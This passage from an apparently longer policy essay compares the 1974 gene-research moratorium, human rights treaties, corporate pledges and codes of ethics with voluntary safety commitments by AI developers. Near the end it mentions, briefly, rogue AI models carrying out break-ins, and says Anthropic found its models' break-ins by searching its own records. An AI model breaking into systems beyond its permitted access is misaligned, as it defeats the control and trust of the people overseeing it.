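In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that they did not naturally have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers only to think carefully about a third kind, splicing in ordinary animal DNA. They also asked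 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write safety rules, and called for an international meeting.

About 150 people came to that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers met in 2017 to write their own principles. The biologists decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into rules that anyone working on its grants had to follow.

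No one is known to have broken the moratorium during the seven months it lasted, and several things made it easy to keep. The letter described the forbidden experiments precisely enough that any biologist could tell whether a project was covered. Its signers included Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were among the scientists best placed to do those experiments, so others could hold back without falling behind them. Cohen also controlled a key material, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and asked laboratories that wanted it for assurances about how they would use it.

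Breaking the 1974 pause would have gained a scientist very little. Biologists earned their reputations by publishing, and they could hardly publish an experiment that colleagues had publicly agreed not to do. Most of the American laboratories depended on the same funder. The pause was also short, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. Commercial pressure was slight, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first company to make money from the technique, until April 1976. Scientists also feared that legislators or courts would take over if they did nothing. At Asilomar, lawyers told them what they might owe if someone fell ill, and by many accounts this made them deliberate more seriously on the last night.

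The moratorium was a specific promise but hardly divisive, because the people it bound mostly agreed to it. In terms of the earlier six-firm example, it combined real depth with nearly full participation, and required little sacrifice.

Researchers did break the later rules once they were racing for something valuable. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to isolate the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approvals he needed at home, and the NIH took away some of his funding. The NIH could penalize researchers this way because its rules were conditions of its grants. It could not penalize private companies in the same way,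 though many said they would follow the rules.

The NIH also relaxed its rules from the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared. This only superficially resembles an AI company loosening its own policy, because a public body made the change, its advisory committee met in the open, and the laboratories that stood to gain did not have the final say.

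A later case shows that one scientist who does not need advance approval from funders and journals can defeat the purpose of a consensus statement. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Most scientists followed this advice, but in November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had worked largely in secret, and apparently expected fame. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

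### Human rights treaties

Governments sign human rights treaties easily, often without intending to change much. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over almost forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women in politics. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't, but the advantage disappeared when she controlled for factors such as wealth, war and democracy. In several comparisons, the countries that ratified did worse than expected, though full democracies were a partial exception. Hathaway suggested that ratifying can relieve the pressure for reform, because it lets a government take credit for a position without acting on it.

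Her result has two possible weaknesses. Governments under pressure over torture may be more likely to ratify, in which case bad records would lead to ratification rather than result from it. The scores may also not be comparable over time. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the people who write human rights reports have come to look harder and count more things as abuse, so a country that has not changed gets a worse score than it would have thirty years earlier. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture had better records, not worse.

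Jana von Stein's 2005 study dealt with selection more directly. It examined the clause of the International Monetary Fund's treaty that forbids governments to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to comply together, to allow for unmeasured differences between countries, such as political will. Most of the treaty's apparent effect then vanished, which suggested that it mainly screened out countries that would not have complied. Simmons and Hopkins replied by matching signers with non-signers that had looked similar beforehand, and they still found a substantial effect, close to the original estimate. They thought von Stein's result depended on strong statistical assumptions. Capable researchers thus reached opposite conclusions about the same treaty and the same countries, with far more cases than anyone will have for AI companies.

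Beth Simmons returned to the question in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) and asked who inside a country could make use of a treaty. To deal with selection, she relied partly on features that affect whether a country ratifies but should not affect how its police behave, such as how difficult its constitution makes ratification. She found that ratifying the torture convention reduced torture mainly in countries between dictatorship and stable democracy. People in settled democracies already had other protections, while nobody in settled dictatorships could safely use the treaty. An average over all countries can hide this effect, which may be why Lupu found no significant effect of the torture convention overall.

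Simmons says that a treaty can put a subject on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and give campaigners a reason to think they might win. Japan passed an equal employment law in 1985, the year it ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, because officials and women's groups could point out that the country needed such a law to comply. A treaty can have these effects even if the government was not sincere when it signed.

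### Corporate pledges

Chemical companies had a serious reputation problem after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles that all its members had to adopt. For years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties.

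Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used official figures on toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, to compare members' progress with that of non-members in the same industries. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members.

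Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. They estimated that the programme raised toxic pollution by about 16% but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion at one plant makes the news and damages every chemical company, whereas gradual pollution mostly doesn't. If so, companies acted on the part of the pledge where failure would embarrass them. AI developers may have similar priorities, since a break-in by a rogue model gets far more attention than a weak internal audit. The trade association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests that it too doubted it could rely on members' word.

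In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American lobby group, promising to serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies which decision-maker had approved signing it, and 47 of the 48 that answered said their boards had not. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) argues that chief executives would normally take a major change of policy to the board, so most of them evidently did not regard this as one. The signatures on the extinction statement likewise did not mark a major change of policy.

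Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the Roundtable's signers with other companies in the same industries. In the years before they signed, the signers had broken environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties. Because these violations came first, they aren't evidence of the statement's effect, but they do show that companies with worse records can be more likely to sign. Responsible Care also attracted companies with poor records, whereas among AI companies the more worried ones signed first.

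Investors have a similar text, the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006. Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon found that American mutual funds attracted more money after their managers signed, but the environmental and social ratings of the shares the funds held did not improve on average. Other researchers found that signers outside the United States did tend to hold better-rated companies. Customers there may have been checking more carefully, or the investors who signed may have been different to begin with.

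DuPont's pledge on CFCs is a closer parallel to an AI company's if-then commitment. In the mid-1970s DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, and it publicly pledged to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health by damaging the ozone layer. In February 1988 three US senators wrote to remind the company of its pledge. On 4 March the chief executive replied that the science did not justify stopping. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

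The promise was not the only cause. Governments had agreed the previous September, in the Montreal Protocol, to halve the use of CFCs, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes. But the senators had been able to quote DuPont's written condition, and an independent panel decided that the evidence met it, eleven days after DuPont had concluded that it did not.

### A code of ethics on its own

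A broad text might influence individual engineers, rather than organisations, by reminding them of principles when they make a decision. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, on matters such as reporting a colleague's misconduct or handling customers' data. Only some participants first saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing. There was no observable difference between the two groups' answers.

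In the experiment, developers only looked briefly at a code and then answered hypothetical questions with nothing at stake. The experiment did not test a code that an employer enforces or that a profession teaches for years, as medicine does. It also did not test the effect of common knowledge, because developers read the code alone and did not learn what their colleagues thought.

### When broad texts worked

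The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is probably the best case for a broad text. Thirty-five governments signed it, including the Soviet Union, which mainly wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. The Act was not a binding treaty, and its passage on human rights was general enough for Moscow to accept. In May 1976 a small group of Soviet dissidents began collecting evidence that their government was violating it, and Czech and Polish groups soon did the same. The Act also provided for follow-up meetings, where Western diplomats read out the cases. Soviet police arrested many of the dissidents, and the Moscow group had to disband in 1982, so any success was slow and the people involved suffered badly. Historians still argue about how much the Act contributed to the end of communist rule. But it let citizens cite commitments their own governments had signed, and those governments had agreed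 to a date when they would be questioned about them.

Broad texts seem to need both terms that people can invoke and someone to check whether they are followed. The women's groups Simmons studied had a treaty to invoke, and courts and legislators to turn to. The Roundtable's statement gave workers no right they could claim, and no one was assigned to check on it. Of the AI texts, the extinction statement is closer to the Roundtable's, though politicians have still cited it. *Pacing the Frontier* at least asks for specific tools, so people can check whether they get built.

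Narrow texts worked when the people bound by them controlled enough of the activity to make a difference and could not easily back out. Members of the mine-ban treaty had destroyed their stockpiles. Berg's colleagues held the materials and depended on a shared funder, which then put the rules in writing. Outsiders could also tell what each text covered, whether mines or particular types of DNA. DuPont's promise was vaguer, and the company kept it only after an outside panel and a treaty had left it less room to argue.

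### Where AI differs

| | Landmine treaty | 1974 moratorium | A pause in frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Well over a hundred governments | At most a few dozen laboratories at first | About a dozen companies, in several countries |
| What they gave up | A cheap weapon, partly replaceable | Some experiments, for seven months | Possibly their place in the market |
| Who could notice a breach | Victims, deminers, journalists | Funders, journals, rival scientists | Mostly the company's own staff |
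| If one refused | Members still made their own land safer | An accident was still possible | The refuser could cause the harm alone |

The small number of AI developers ought to help, since a dozen companies can talk to one another more easily than a hundred governments can. But it also makes almost every developer "critical" in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. An agreement to slow AI would hardly be worth signing without the leading laboratories, whereas the mine-ban campaign could succeed without the United States. A cascade is also harder to recognise among so few developers. The Seoul deadline explains much of the timing of safety frameworks, even though their spread looks like a cascade.

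AI also changes faster than the texts written about it. An anti-personnel mine is the same thing today as in 1997, whereas Anthropic rewrote its definition of a "highly capable" model twice in five months. Biologists lost little by pausing for seven months in 1974, but for an AI company, seven months can be longer than the gap between two generations of models. A pause is also easier to reverse than the destruction of a stockpile. Finland needs years to replace its mines, but a developer that has kept its chips and staff can restart a training run in a day.

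Money is probably the largest difference between AI and gene research. Berg and Cohen gave up some scientific priority, but so did their rivals. AI developers would give up revenue that their investors expect and that pays for the next model. The trouble over the insulin gene in 1977 suggests how quickly restraint can weaken when a valuable result is within reach, even in a small field where people knew one another and the funder had written rules.

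Outsiders also find it harder to see what an AI developer is doing. Mines leave craters and victims, and gene-splicing experiments brought scientists little benefit until they were published, but a company can use an unreleased model for months without telling anyone. Closer monitoring also makes a record look worse, as Fariss found with human rights reports. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins by searching its own records. A company that had searched less would have reported fewer break-ins and ranked better on a count of disclosed incidents.
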